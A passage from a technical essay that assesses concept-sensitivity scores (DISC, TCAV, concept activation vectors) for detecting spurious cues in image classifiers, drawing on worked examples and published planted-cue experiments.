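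### Four ways for the score to mislead

The cat-and-bed example from the previous section lacks the large numbers that the theorem assumes, so it offers a simple way to see what happens when the assumptions fail. Its embedding has one number for shape and one for beds. In the original case, only the cats in environment 1 are on beds, and the classifier is untrained. The table gives hypothetical calculations, not published results, for this case and three variations. Each pair of tendency scores is for environments 1 and 2.

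| Case | Shape: tendency scores | Shape: variance | Bed: tendency scores | Bed: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.016 |
| Every cat on a bed in both environments | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| Classifier relies only on beds | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05, 0 | 0.0006 |
| Classifier gives every correct class 99% | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.005, 0 | 0.000006 |

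In the second row the bed's variance is zero, so the score misses it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if beds always accompany cats in the training data, the data cannot show which of the two is the invariant concept. But the variance can also be zero when the cue is imperfect. If 80% of the cats are on beds in each environment, the bed's tendency score is 0.2 in both, even though the data contain plenty of cats without beds. Better environments would expose the bed in that case. This could matter for Waterbirds, where the clusters captured only part of the background cue.

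The third row is more worrying because the ranking is the wrong way round. Here the classifier has learned to use only beds. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if there is a bed and 0.5 if there is not. In environment 1, the cats are on beds and have errors of 0.1, while the dogs have errors of 0.5, so the push towards shape is (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.30. In environment 2 there are no beds, so every error is 0.5 and the push towards shape is 0.50. The push towards beds is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. Shape therefore has 16 times the variance of beds, although it is the causal feature and the classifier ignores it. Shape has the higher variance whenever the probability of "cat" given a bed is above 0.75.

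This is the effect described by the last term of the proof's formula, here with the ordinary classification loss. In this example the state would not last, because training in both environments strongly favours shape and the classifier would soon start using it. But DISC recalculates the ranking in every epoch and acts on it, so during such a phase it would treat the cat's own features as spurious and mix pictures of them into photographs of dogs.

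As the previous section showed, a close fit to the training images lowers the score whatever the classifier relies on. In the last row, each error is 0.01 instead of 0.5, so the tendency scores are 50 times smaller than in the original example and the variances 2,500 times smaller. If all the errors shrink by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Wu and colleagues interpret the fall in sensitivity during DISC training on Waterbirds as a sign that spurious concepts no longer affect the model, but a better fit to the training images could also lower sensitivity.

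A causal feature can also vary because it is not always visible. Suppose the embedding has a third number, equal to 1 if a cat's paws are visible. In environment 1 every cat is standing, and in environment 2 every cat is curled up with its paws hidden. "Paw" has the same value as "bed" in the original example for every image, so it gets the same score of 0.016. No method that uses only these embeddings and labels could tell the two apart. IRM's condition allows this because it applies to the causal features jointly. Shape and paws together have a stable link to the label, even though paws alone do not. The clustering could easily produce such environments, since an embedding that distinguishes cats on beds from other cats may also distinguish close-ups from whole bodies.

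### Can one infer the environments from the data?

IRM needs someone to supply the environments, for example by recording which hospital each X-ray came from, whereas DISC infers them by clustering. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can infer environments reliably for all data without extra information or assumptions.

Lin and colleagues give an example with a binary label and two binary features. In the pooled data, feature 1 agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature 2 agrees 85% of the time. At least two processes could produce these data. In one, feature 1 is causal and agrees 75% of the time in every environment, while feature 2 is spurious and agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other process, feature 2 is causal and agrees 85% of the time in every environment, while feature 1 is spurious and agrees 80% of the time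 in one environment and 70% in the other. If the two environments are equally large, both processes give the same pooled data. A method that uses only pooled data must therefore give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Their theorem shows that, for any data, one can construct another process that generates the same data but has different causal features.

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, making shape the causal feature in one dataset and colour in the other. They compared ordinary training, IRM with the true environments, and EIIL, a method that infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinary classifier. The table gives test accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed.

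| Method | Given the environments? | Shape is causal | Colour is causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the ordinary classifier relies mainly on the spurious feature. In both datasets, colour has the stronger correlation with the label, so the ordinary classifier relies mainly on colour. The assumption therefore holds when colour is spurious but fails when colour is causal, in which case EIIL trains the model to avoid the causal feature.

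DISC makes a similar assumption, that the clusters in an ordinary classifier's embedding differ mainly in their spurious features. The concept bank doesn't solve this problem, because it shows what beds and paws look like but not which of them is part of a cat. People can supply that information. Wu and colleagues supplied some of it by hand when they left "bird" and "beak" out of the Waterbirds candidates, and anyone who reads a ranking of "bed, paw, sofa" can rule out "paw". Lin and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger objection to letting DISC act on its ranking automatically than to using the ranking as a list of possible spurious concepts for a person to check.

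*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports the same difficulty for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. MoleOOD and GIL, two methods that infer environments, failed to recover the true ones and did worse than ordinary training.

One solution is to use extra information, such as the time or place of each photograph. Lin and colleagues derived two conditions that this information must meet for their method, ZIN, to find the causal features. Given the causal features, the inferred environment must provide no further information about the label. For every spurious feature, there must also be a division of the data in which its link to the label differs between groups. In a simulation where the spurious link depended on location, dividing the data by location gave 77% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 26% for dividing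 it by the features alone and 59% for dividing it by the features and labels together. DISC also divides its data by features and labels, but it uses ordinary clustering rather than ZIN's search for the most revealing division, so these figures do not apply directly to DISC.

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) showed that the extra information can sometimes come from the images. Their method, TIVA, finds features that are statistically independent of the label and uses them to divide the data into environments. The brightness of a photograph might qualify if cats and dogs are equally common in bright and dark photographs. Under standard assumptions about causal graphs, a feature that is independent of the label cannot be one of its effects, and it adds no information about the label once the causal features are known. The spurious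 links must still differ between environments. For example, beds would have to appear with cats more often in dark photographs than in bright ones. TIVA does not contradict the impossibility result, because it assumes that such features exist. DISC does not check whether its clusters depend on such features.

Chen and colleagues found two conditions that inferred groups must meet for invariant learning to work. One, "falsity exposure", requires that the link between the label and any spurious feature that predicts it vary across groups. The case with 80% of cats on beds in each environment violates this condition. They also proved that when two spurious features differ in strength, dividing the data as EIIL does can leave the classifier dependent on the weaker one. This is a concern for skin lesion images, where seven artefacts can occur together.

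Their other condition, "label balance", requires every group to have the same class proportions. DISC puts some of every class into each environment but does not equalise the proportions. If its MetaShift clusters matched the true groups exactly, joining cats on sofas with dogs on bikes would give an environment with 39% cats, and joining cats on beds with dogs on benches would give one with 72%. For an untrained classifier, a causal feature that every cat has and no dog has, such as a cat's ears, would then have tendency scores of 0.19 and 0.36 and a variance of about 0.007, nearly half of what the bed scored in the original example. Joining the clusters the other way would give 61% and 51% cats and a variance of only 0.0007. So a causal feature's score can change tenfold depending on how the clusters are randomly joined, unless the batches that DISC uses to estimate the gradients have balanced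 classes.

Knowing the true environments does not guarantee success either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed a linear model with known environments, where the label's effect on the spurious features can differ between environments. If the effect does not differ, no amount of data identifies the causal features. If it does, the number of images needed falls with the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts the number of images needed to a quarter. In simulations, their method identified 20% of the causal features when the difference was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6.

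The number of environments matters too. Zhou and colleagues' condition for exposing every spurious direction requires at least one more environment than there are directions. For seven independent skin-lesion artefacts, the condition would require eight environments, but DISC uses three. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so three can be enough if the artefacts vary in a simpler pattern. Zhou and colleagues also suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and checking the range of the results, which could be done with DISC's clusters. On Waterbirds, the median range across an ordinary classifier's features was 0.22 when the background was strongly biased and 0.42 when the bias was removed. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74% in the first case and 86% in the second.

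### Dividing the variation by the mean

Some of the trouble comes from using the raw variance, which depends on how large the tendency scores are as well as on how much they differ. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a measure that removes the effect of size, called the normalised sensitivity ratio. It applies to any finished model and requires labelled environments, one of which serves as the reference. For a given feature, the analyst replaces each example's value with a random one from the reference environment and records the average absolute change in the model's output. Doing this for every other environment gives a list of average changes, and the ratio is

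NSR = variance of the average changes / (mean of the average changes)²

If the average changes are 1, 2 and 3, the ratio is 0.67 / 4, or about 0.17. In a linear model, halving the feature's weight would halve all three changes and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio can therefore detect a spurious feature that has only a small weight, but it does not show how much a linear model relies on the feature, only that the weight is not zero.

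Vlontzos and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, the ratio is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one, under fairly strict assumptions. The causal features must have the same distribution in every environment, which is more than IRM requires. The spurious features must all shift by the same amount within an environment. There must be at least three environments, at unequal distances from the reference. With only two environments, as DISC uses for MetaShift, one average change remains after setting the reference aside, so the ratio is zero for every feature. A feature that is half causal and half spurious has a ratio roughly a sixteenth as large as that of a purely spurious one.

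Applying the same division to concept sensitivity would correct some of the errors in the cat-and-bed example. When the classifier relies only on beds, shape has a variance of 0.01 and a mean of 0.40, so its variance divided by its squared mean is 0.06. Beds have a variance of 0.0006 and a mean of 0.025, which gives a ratio of 1, so they rank first again. The ratio for beds is also 1 for the untrained classifier and for the one with 99% confidence. The division does not help if beds are equally common in both environments, because their ratio is still zero, or if paws are visible in only one environment, because "paw" still ties with "bed". It would also create a new problem, because tendency scores can be negative, unlike absolute changes in output. An irrelevant concept with scores of 0.01 and −0.009 has a mean close to zero and therefore a ratio of 361.

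In simulations that met their assumptions, with at least five environments and large enough shifts, Vlontzos and colleagues' ratio separated causal from spurious features perfectly. When they placed two environments at equal distances on either side of the reference, the ratio did no better than chance and sometimes worse. Their tests on real data used tables of measurements, not images. On a bicycle-hire dataset with eight causal features and four spurious ones, they measured precision among the seven features ranked most causal. The best versions of the ratio reached 0.75, slightly above the 0.67 that a random order would average, while the variance without the division reached 0.61. The data also broke one of the assumptions, because temperature counted as a causal feature but its average shifted by 6 to 9 °C between environments. On a wine-quality dataset, the best precision was 0.57,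 and a random order would average 0.55.

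## Tests on models trained with a planted cue

It is hard to check a concept score on ordinary photographs because nobody knows for certain which concepts the classifier relies on. To get around this, experimenters add an artificial cue, such as a caption or a hospital tag, to the training images and choose how strongly it correlates with a class. They then add the cue to test images, or remove it, to measure how much the trained classifier's output depends on it. A good score should be high for a cue that the classifier uses and low for one that it ignores.

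These planted-cue experiments test directional sensitivity, mostly with TCAV scores, and not DISC's variance score. Some of the results also apply to DISC because both scores start from a concept activation vector. If the vector for "blurred background" does not capture the blur, both scores will miss it, and neither can detect a concept that is not on the list. Errors that arise because TCAV counts signs do not apply to DISC, because its score accounts for magnitude.

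### Captions that are sometimes wrong

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom. In the cleanest version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In noisier versions, they replaced some captions with random words, so a picture of a cab might have the caption "rabbit". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to identify the class from the picture, the caption or both.

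To find out whether each network had learned the object or the caption, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept, based on photographs from the class, and a caption concept, based on images with the caption intact and all other pixels shuffled.

The reported results cover two of the classes, cabs and cucumbers. The networks recognised cabs well without captions at every noise level, and the image concept for cabs always had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the image concept's score.

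Kim and colleagues describe this as a close match, but their evidence is a graph of four networks, without a correlation coefficient. They also measured what the networks used only indirectly. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify the picture alone, but the network might still use a caption when there is one. For example, it might recognise every uncaptioned cab but classify a cab captioned "zebra" as a zebra.

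They also asked 50 people to answer the same question using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. People identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Nobody in this experiment interpreted TCAV scores, so it does not show that people do better with them.

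### Bars whose colour matches their orientation

Goyal and colleagues found a case in which TCAV fails badly. Their classifier labels images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical bars are green.

Because the bars are drawn, Goyal and colleagues could compute the *causal concept effect* (the measure of reliance introduced earlier) exactly. They redrew each test bar in the other colour, with the same position and width, and averaged the differences in output. The effect was zero because the network had learned to ignore colour, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

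They suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably made the TCAV score misleading. The images used to build the CAV could cause this. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, orientation (1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical) and colour (1 for red, −1 for green). The weights for "horizontal" are (2, 0), so colour has no effect. If the example images come from the biased training set, nine in ten red bars are horizontal. The average red image is then (0.8, 1) and the average green one (−0.8, −1). Subtracting the green average from the red gives a "red" vector that points along (0.62, 0.78), and its dot product with the weights is about 1.2. Every image therefore has a positive directional sensitivity to red, so the TCAV score is 1.0.

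A trained linear classifier may rely less on orientation, since some red bars are vertical. But the TCAV score at the embedding depends only on the sign of the dot product between the gradient and the concept vector, so a product of 0.001 would also give a score of 1.0. Some variants of TCAV keep the magnitude. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes one that adds up the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the image. This would shrink a false alarm caused by a slight reliance on orientation, but not one caused by a vector that mixes color and orientation as heavily as (0.62, 0.78).

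Mixed vectors are also a problem for DISC, although its synthetic concept images avoid this particular cause. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a CAV can classify its example images accurately while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept but aren't part of it.

Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with other levels of bias and other images. For one task, they pasted a cut-out object onto pictures of bathrooms and showers. For another, they trained classifiers to tell women from men, with blonde hair as the planted cue. They changed the hair colour with StarGAN, an image-editing network, so the effects for faces are approximate.

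| Cue | Share of each class with the cue | Causal concept effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
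| Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Blonde hair | 98% and 2% | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 95% and 5% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The TCAV score is never below 0.72, even when the network ignores the cue, so its size is a poor measure of how much the network relies on the cue. But within each task, it ranks the networks in nearly the right order. The ranking is also roughly right on a fourth dataset, handwritten digits in which each digit has its own typical colour. As Goyal and colleagues made the colours more variable, the effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and the figure they give for TCAV fell from 0.16 to 0.12.

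Two things weaken this evidence. The network trained on the 90% bars breaks the pattern, since its score of 1.0 is higher than the 0.96 of a network with an effect of 0.47. The table also compares one concept across several networks, while DISC has to rank many concepts within one network, and a score that compares networks well can still rank concepts badly.

Planting a cue does not guarantee that a network will use it. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When two scenes were easy to tell apart, the networks learned to classify them without using the pasted object.

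### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people would discover a cue they did not know about. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case, they planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared in images of children before puberty.

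They first checked what each model had learned. They took images that had no cue and that the model did not already assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They called this the spurious score. A model scoring above 0.85 for any of the cues counted as "spurious", and one scoring below 0.1 for all three cues and every class counted as "normal". They then compared the explanations that each method gave for the two kinds of model, using three measures of reliability:

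- *Known spurious signal detection* uses a spurious model and images with the cue. The explanation should single out the cue.
- *Cause for concern* compares spurious and normal models on images without the cue. If the explanations are alike, someone who does not know about the cue gets no warning.
- *False alarm* compares the two kinds of model on images with the cue. If the explanations are alike, the method wrongly suggests that the normal model relies on the cue.

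They tested TCAV mainly on the hand X-rays. The ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. They trained each concept vector 100 times and compared the resulting scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them by name, but it missed the blur even then. The scores of the six anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so testing only those concepts would not have revealed the problem. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so that nobody has to name the cue. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

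Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV raises few false alarms, but their evidence is confusing. On the false-alarm measure, the rankings they compared did not differ significantly. By the measure's own definition, that would suggest that normal and spurious models look alike. Adebayo and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that normal models do not rely on the cues, and they also cite a comparison of average scores.

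DISC also requires someone to name the cue. Its concept bank has an entry for "stripes" that might pick up the planted pattern, but little in its list of colours, textures and household objects resembles a hospital tag. If every X-ray from before puberty has a tag, DISC faces two further problems, described earlier, that TCAV does not. The link between the tag and the class does not vary between environments, and a network that relies on the tag makes few training errors on that class.

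### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a type of saliency map, and influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction.

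| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and knew about possible cues rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. This fits the finding that TCAV works for visible cues that somebody thinks to test. But informed and uninformed users differed less than this result suggests. Both groups rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, and the informed group was more sceptical of both models. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support many further conclusions.

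### Why the studies disagree about false alarms

TCAV gave a perfect score to a colour that Goyal and colleagues' network did not use, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found few false alarms. The most likely explanation is the training data. Adebayo and colleagues planted cues to create their spurious models, but their normal models seem to have been trained on the original images. If so, no tag went with an age group in the normal models' training data, and nothing in that data would have led the models to represent the two in similar ways. Goyal and colleagues' network was trained on data in which colour and class were strongly correlated, but it learned to classify without using colour.

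Training repeated CAVs can prevent a false alarm when a network does not use tags, because the sign of its directional sensitivity will vary among the 100 vectors and TCAV's significance test will reject the concept. Repetition does not help if the example images mix red with horizontal, because every vector is then biased in the same direction and the false alarm passes the test.

Goyal and colleagues' setup is closer to a real audit, where people usually suspect a cue because it is correlated with the label in the training data and want to know whether the model uses it. A method that has only been shown to correctly find no reliance on the cue in models trained on clean data has not been shown to answer that question. Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds also leave out every model with a spurious score between 0.1 and 0.85, so their results cannot show whether TCAV scores rise as models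 rely more on the cue.

### Newer experiments

Two papers include a check of whether the model relies on the planted cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) plants a sound in one class of recordings. It counts the shortcut as learned only if the model does significantly better on test recordings with the sound than on those without it, and the result determines what counts as a correct explanation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare a class's logits on matched images with and without the cue, and keep only pairs where the difference is large enough. Their datasets include Waterbirds, where the background can be swapped behind the same bird. Neither paper tests TCAV, but either check would have shown that the network had not learned the 90% bars as a cue.

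The most favourable new evidence for directional sensitivity comes from multimodal models, which take images and text and produce text. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, fine-tuned such models on simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. They varied how strongly each feature correlated with the label and measured its true effect on a balanced test set. They used the average directional sensitivity over all the images, which, unlike a TCAV score, keeps the magnitude.

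Across 800 combinations of feature, bias and training run, this average had a correlation of 0.53 with the true effect. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed for the two position pairs, left/right and top/bottom. For two of the other pairs, the expected concept names did not work, so Janizek and colleagues chose new ones after looking at the top of the ranking, such as "loops" and "spots" in place of "empty" and "filled". Replacing names this way is reasonable for exploring a model, but it makes the agreement look somewhat better than a user with a fixed list could expect.

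Janizek and colleagues then tried to mislead the method. In training, the second feature of each pair went with the negative label, but in the images used to compute the scores it mostly went with the positive one. Average directional sensitivity had the right sign for this feature in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for a baseline that only correlated the concept with the model's outputs. So a correlation in the example images need not make the result wrong, though the test with coloured bars might suggest otherwise. This is possibly because the method finds its vectors by regression, which can separate two correlated features if enough images show one without the other. However, the misleading feature did help predict the label in training, in the opposite direction. The experiment did not include a feature that was strongly correlated with the label in training but that the model did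 not use, which is the case where TCAV failed on the bars.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results for TCAV. They planted a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points. As the block became more common, the classifiers relied on it more and on real concepts less, so the average score of the real concepts should have fallen. TCAV's average did not follow this change reliably. The correlation was 0.27 on photographs of faces and −0.42 on everyday scenes, and neither was statistically significant. Their own method, which hides a concept in the image and measures the change in output, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, respectively.

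A TCAV score uses only the sign of each directional sensitivity, not its size, so it may not fall when a classifier relies less on real concepts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against TCAV scores than against directional sensitivity itself.

Tokas and colleagues also compared concepts within a single model, which is closer to what DISC's ranking has to do. They blacked out each concept in 100 images, measured the average drop in the class's probability, and checked whether TCAV ranked the concepts in the same order. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, was between 0.19 and 0.32 for three networks trained on faces and between 0.03 and 0.12 for three trained on everyday scenes. Their own method scored between 0.26 and 0.62, but it has an advantage because it also hides parts of the image. TCAV's low agreement is harder to dismiss, although a black patch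 is an unnatural edit that can itself affect a classifier's output.

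## How accurately a concept vector represents its concept

In the coloured-bar experiment, TCAV's false alarm probably came from a "red" vector that also contained "horizontal". A misdirected vector would distort DISC's score too. Suppose two environments differ only in how often the cats are on beds, so the difference between their gradients points along the true "bed" direction. The score is then proportional to the square of the CAV's dot product with that difference. If the CAV has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the true direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), "bed" gets only 0.62², or 38%, of the score it should have. A harmless concept whose vector has the same similarity to the true "bed" direction also gets 38% of that score.

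### Accurate vectors that detect something else

Analysts usually check a CAV by testing how well it separates new images with the concept from new images without it. *Probing the Probes* describes an experiment that shows how little this check guarantees. The researchers took 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, from the Broden collection and recorded the activations of a ResNet-50 network. For each object, they built a deliberately misaligned vector in three steps:

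1. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this classifier on further images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them.
3. They trained another classifier to tell these 50 false positives from ordinary images without the object.

No image in the last step contained the object, yet the resulting classifier detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. The misaligned and ordinary vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. In visualisations, the ordinary "car" vector seemed to respond to roads and vegetation, which faded when the researchers removed the part it shared with the misaligned vector.

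The similarity of 0.62 is partly expected, because the false positives are images that extend far along the ordinary vector, and a classifier that learns to detect them is bound to point in a somewhat similar direction. They can also share real features with the object, as a van shares wheels with a car. The accuracy result is harder to dismiss. A test on ordinary photographs barely distinguishes a vector for cars from a vector for things that accompany or resemble cars.

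The paper proposes three kinds of test that do more to separate the two:

- *Hard accuracy* is the accuracy after the background of every test image has been swapped for a random image without the object.
- The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive contributions to the classifier's output that come from inside the object's outline.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the vector responds to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image or replacing the background. If Δz is the change in the activations and the CAV v has length 1, the robustness is 1 minus the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

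The table compares three ways of computing a vector. "Outline" vectors are trained to mark where the object is, which requires images with hand-drawn outlines. "Pooled" vectors give each feature the same weight at every position in the image.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 83% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
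| Difference of averages | 80% | 54% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Outline | 63% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Classifier weights, pooled | 85% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 82% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Outline, pooled | 73% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The usual kind of concept vector does little better than guessing on images with new backgrounds. Some of that drop may come from the network rather than the vector, because objects on random backgrounds look odd and the network may represent them poorly. The robustness scores are less impressive than they look, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes a score close to 1 easy to get.

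Pooling improved hard accuracy for all three kinds of vector. DISC gets this benefit automatically because a ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions just before the embedding.

Even a badly aligned vector can partly represent its concept. Across the network's 1,000 classes, TCAV scores for "dog" were around 0.7 for dog breeds and near 0.5 for most other classes.

### Why a classifier's weights can point the wrong way

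Roads distort a "car" vector because they often appear with cars. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2025) showed that features unrelated to the concept can also distort the vector. A linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of images as well as possible, and it can often separate them better by using unrelated features to cancel out noise.

Suppose a bed raises the first number of the embedding by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true "bed" direction is (1, 0). The brightness of the photograph raises or lowers both numbers equally, so a high first number can come from either a bed or a bright photograph. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the effect of brightness. If brightness is the main source of variation, the classifier's weights therefore end up close to (1, −1). These weights separate the photographs well but point about 45° away from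 the true direction.

An error of this size can reverse the sign of directional sensitivity. If the weights for a class are (1, 2), adding a bed raises the class's logit by 1. The classifier's vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). Its dot product with the class weights is 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71, so under TCAV beds would appear to lower the logit.

Pahde and colleagues propose a different vector, which they call a pattern-CAV:

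h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄) / (n σ²)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, and t is 1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it does not. The bars mark averages, σ² is the variance of t, and n is the number of images. The formula measures how much each activation changes with the concept label. For two labels, it gives the same direction as the difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept. In the example, the brightness averages out and the pattern-CAV points along (1, 0).

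In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues gave a class the weights (1, −1) and a concept the direction (1, 1), so the true sensitivity was zero. They then rotated the direction of the noise. The pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, but the support vector machine's result depended on the angle.

They also tested real networks on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds. They made ten classes, each defined by one part, such as the wings or the beak, and varied the other parts at random. A network can succeed only by using the defining parts, so TCAV scores for those parts should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. The scores for two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, were as far from 0.5 as possible with pattern-CAVs, but closer to it with classifier weights.

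For "wing" in VGG16, the classifier's vector gave the wrong sign. Directional sensitivity at that layer is a sum over positions in the image, and negative values from noise outweighed the positive values from the wing. Every kind of vector got a perfect result on ResNet18, so the problem depends on the network. Pahde and colleagues' summary measure averages the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a vector with the wrong sign on every image would have scored perfectly.

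### Which kind of vector suits DISC

In the table above, the difference of averages (a pattern-CAV) does slightly worse than the classifier weights on all four measures. This seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues, but the two papers deal with different distractions. In the bed example, brightness varied independently of beds, so it averaged out. Roads do not average out of car pictures, because most of the pictures contain a road. A classifier can learn to give roads less weight from the few car pictures without them, but those pictures hardly change an average. *Probing the Probes* also found that classifier weights kept improving with more example images, while pattern-CAVs did not.

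The case for pattern-CAVs may not apply to DISC. DISC's tendency score uses the vector to detect beds, and Pahde and colleagues say that classifier weights may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. In the example, the vector (0.71, −0.71) responds to beds but not to brightness, while the pattern-CAV (1, 0) responds to both. If the cat photographs in one environment were brighter, the pattern-CAV would give "bed" a high concept sensitivity even if beds were equally common in every environment.

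On the other hand, the tendency score is also the rate at which training changes directional sensitivity, and the pattern-CAV would measure that more accurately. Wu and colleagues compute their concept vectors with a support vector machine. They tested several variants of DISC but none with another kind of vector, so it is unclear which kind would give the better ranking.

### How much 150 negatives leave to chance

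A CAV also depends on which random negative images the analyst draws. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proved that if the positive images stay the same, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives. The variance of directional sensitivity falls at the same rate. Experiments with 10 to 300 negatives confirmed the pattern in models for images, text, tables, and images combined with text.

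Since the typical error is the square root of the variance, halving the error would take four times as many negatives, 600 instead of DISC's 150. The extra negatives could come from the existing images of the other 223 concepts in the full bank, which total 44,600. But the theory covers only the error from drawing negatives, and DISC's 150 positives add error too. If the vector is a difference of averages and both sets of images are equally varied, each set contributes half of the variance. Going from 150 to 600 negatives would then reduce the total variance by only 38%.

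Chance errors tend to raise a concept's sensitivity score because the formula squares the product of the vector and the gradients. Suppose the true "lamp" direction is perpendicular to the difference between two environments, so its score should be 0. If chance tilts the vector so that its product with that difference is 0.1 or −0.1, the score is 0.0025 either way. Averaging the vectors from several draws before squaring would reduce this error, but averaging their scores would not remove it.

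Schnoor and colleagues explained that TCAV scores can keep fluctuating even when the concept vector is stable, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores over many runs with a modest number of negative examples. For applications that need a stable vector, they recommend using as many negatives as possible and computing the vector as a difference of averages, which they cite as about 46 times faster than logistic regression. That speed would help DISC, which recalculates its vectors throughout training.

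More negatives only make the vector settle on one direction. If roads accompany cars in the example images, that direction will still include roads.

### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues studied three more ways a vector can represent something other than the concept it is labelled with. Much of their evidence comes from Elements, a dataset they made of simple drawn shapes with controlled colours and textures.

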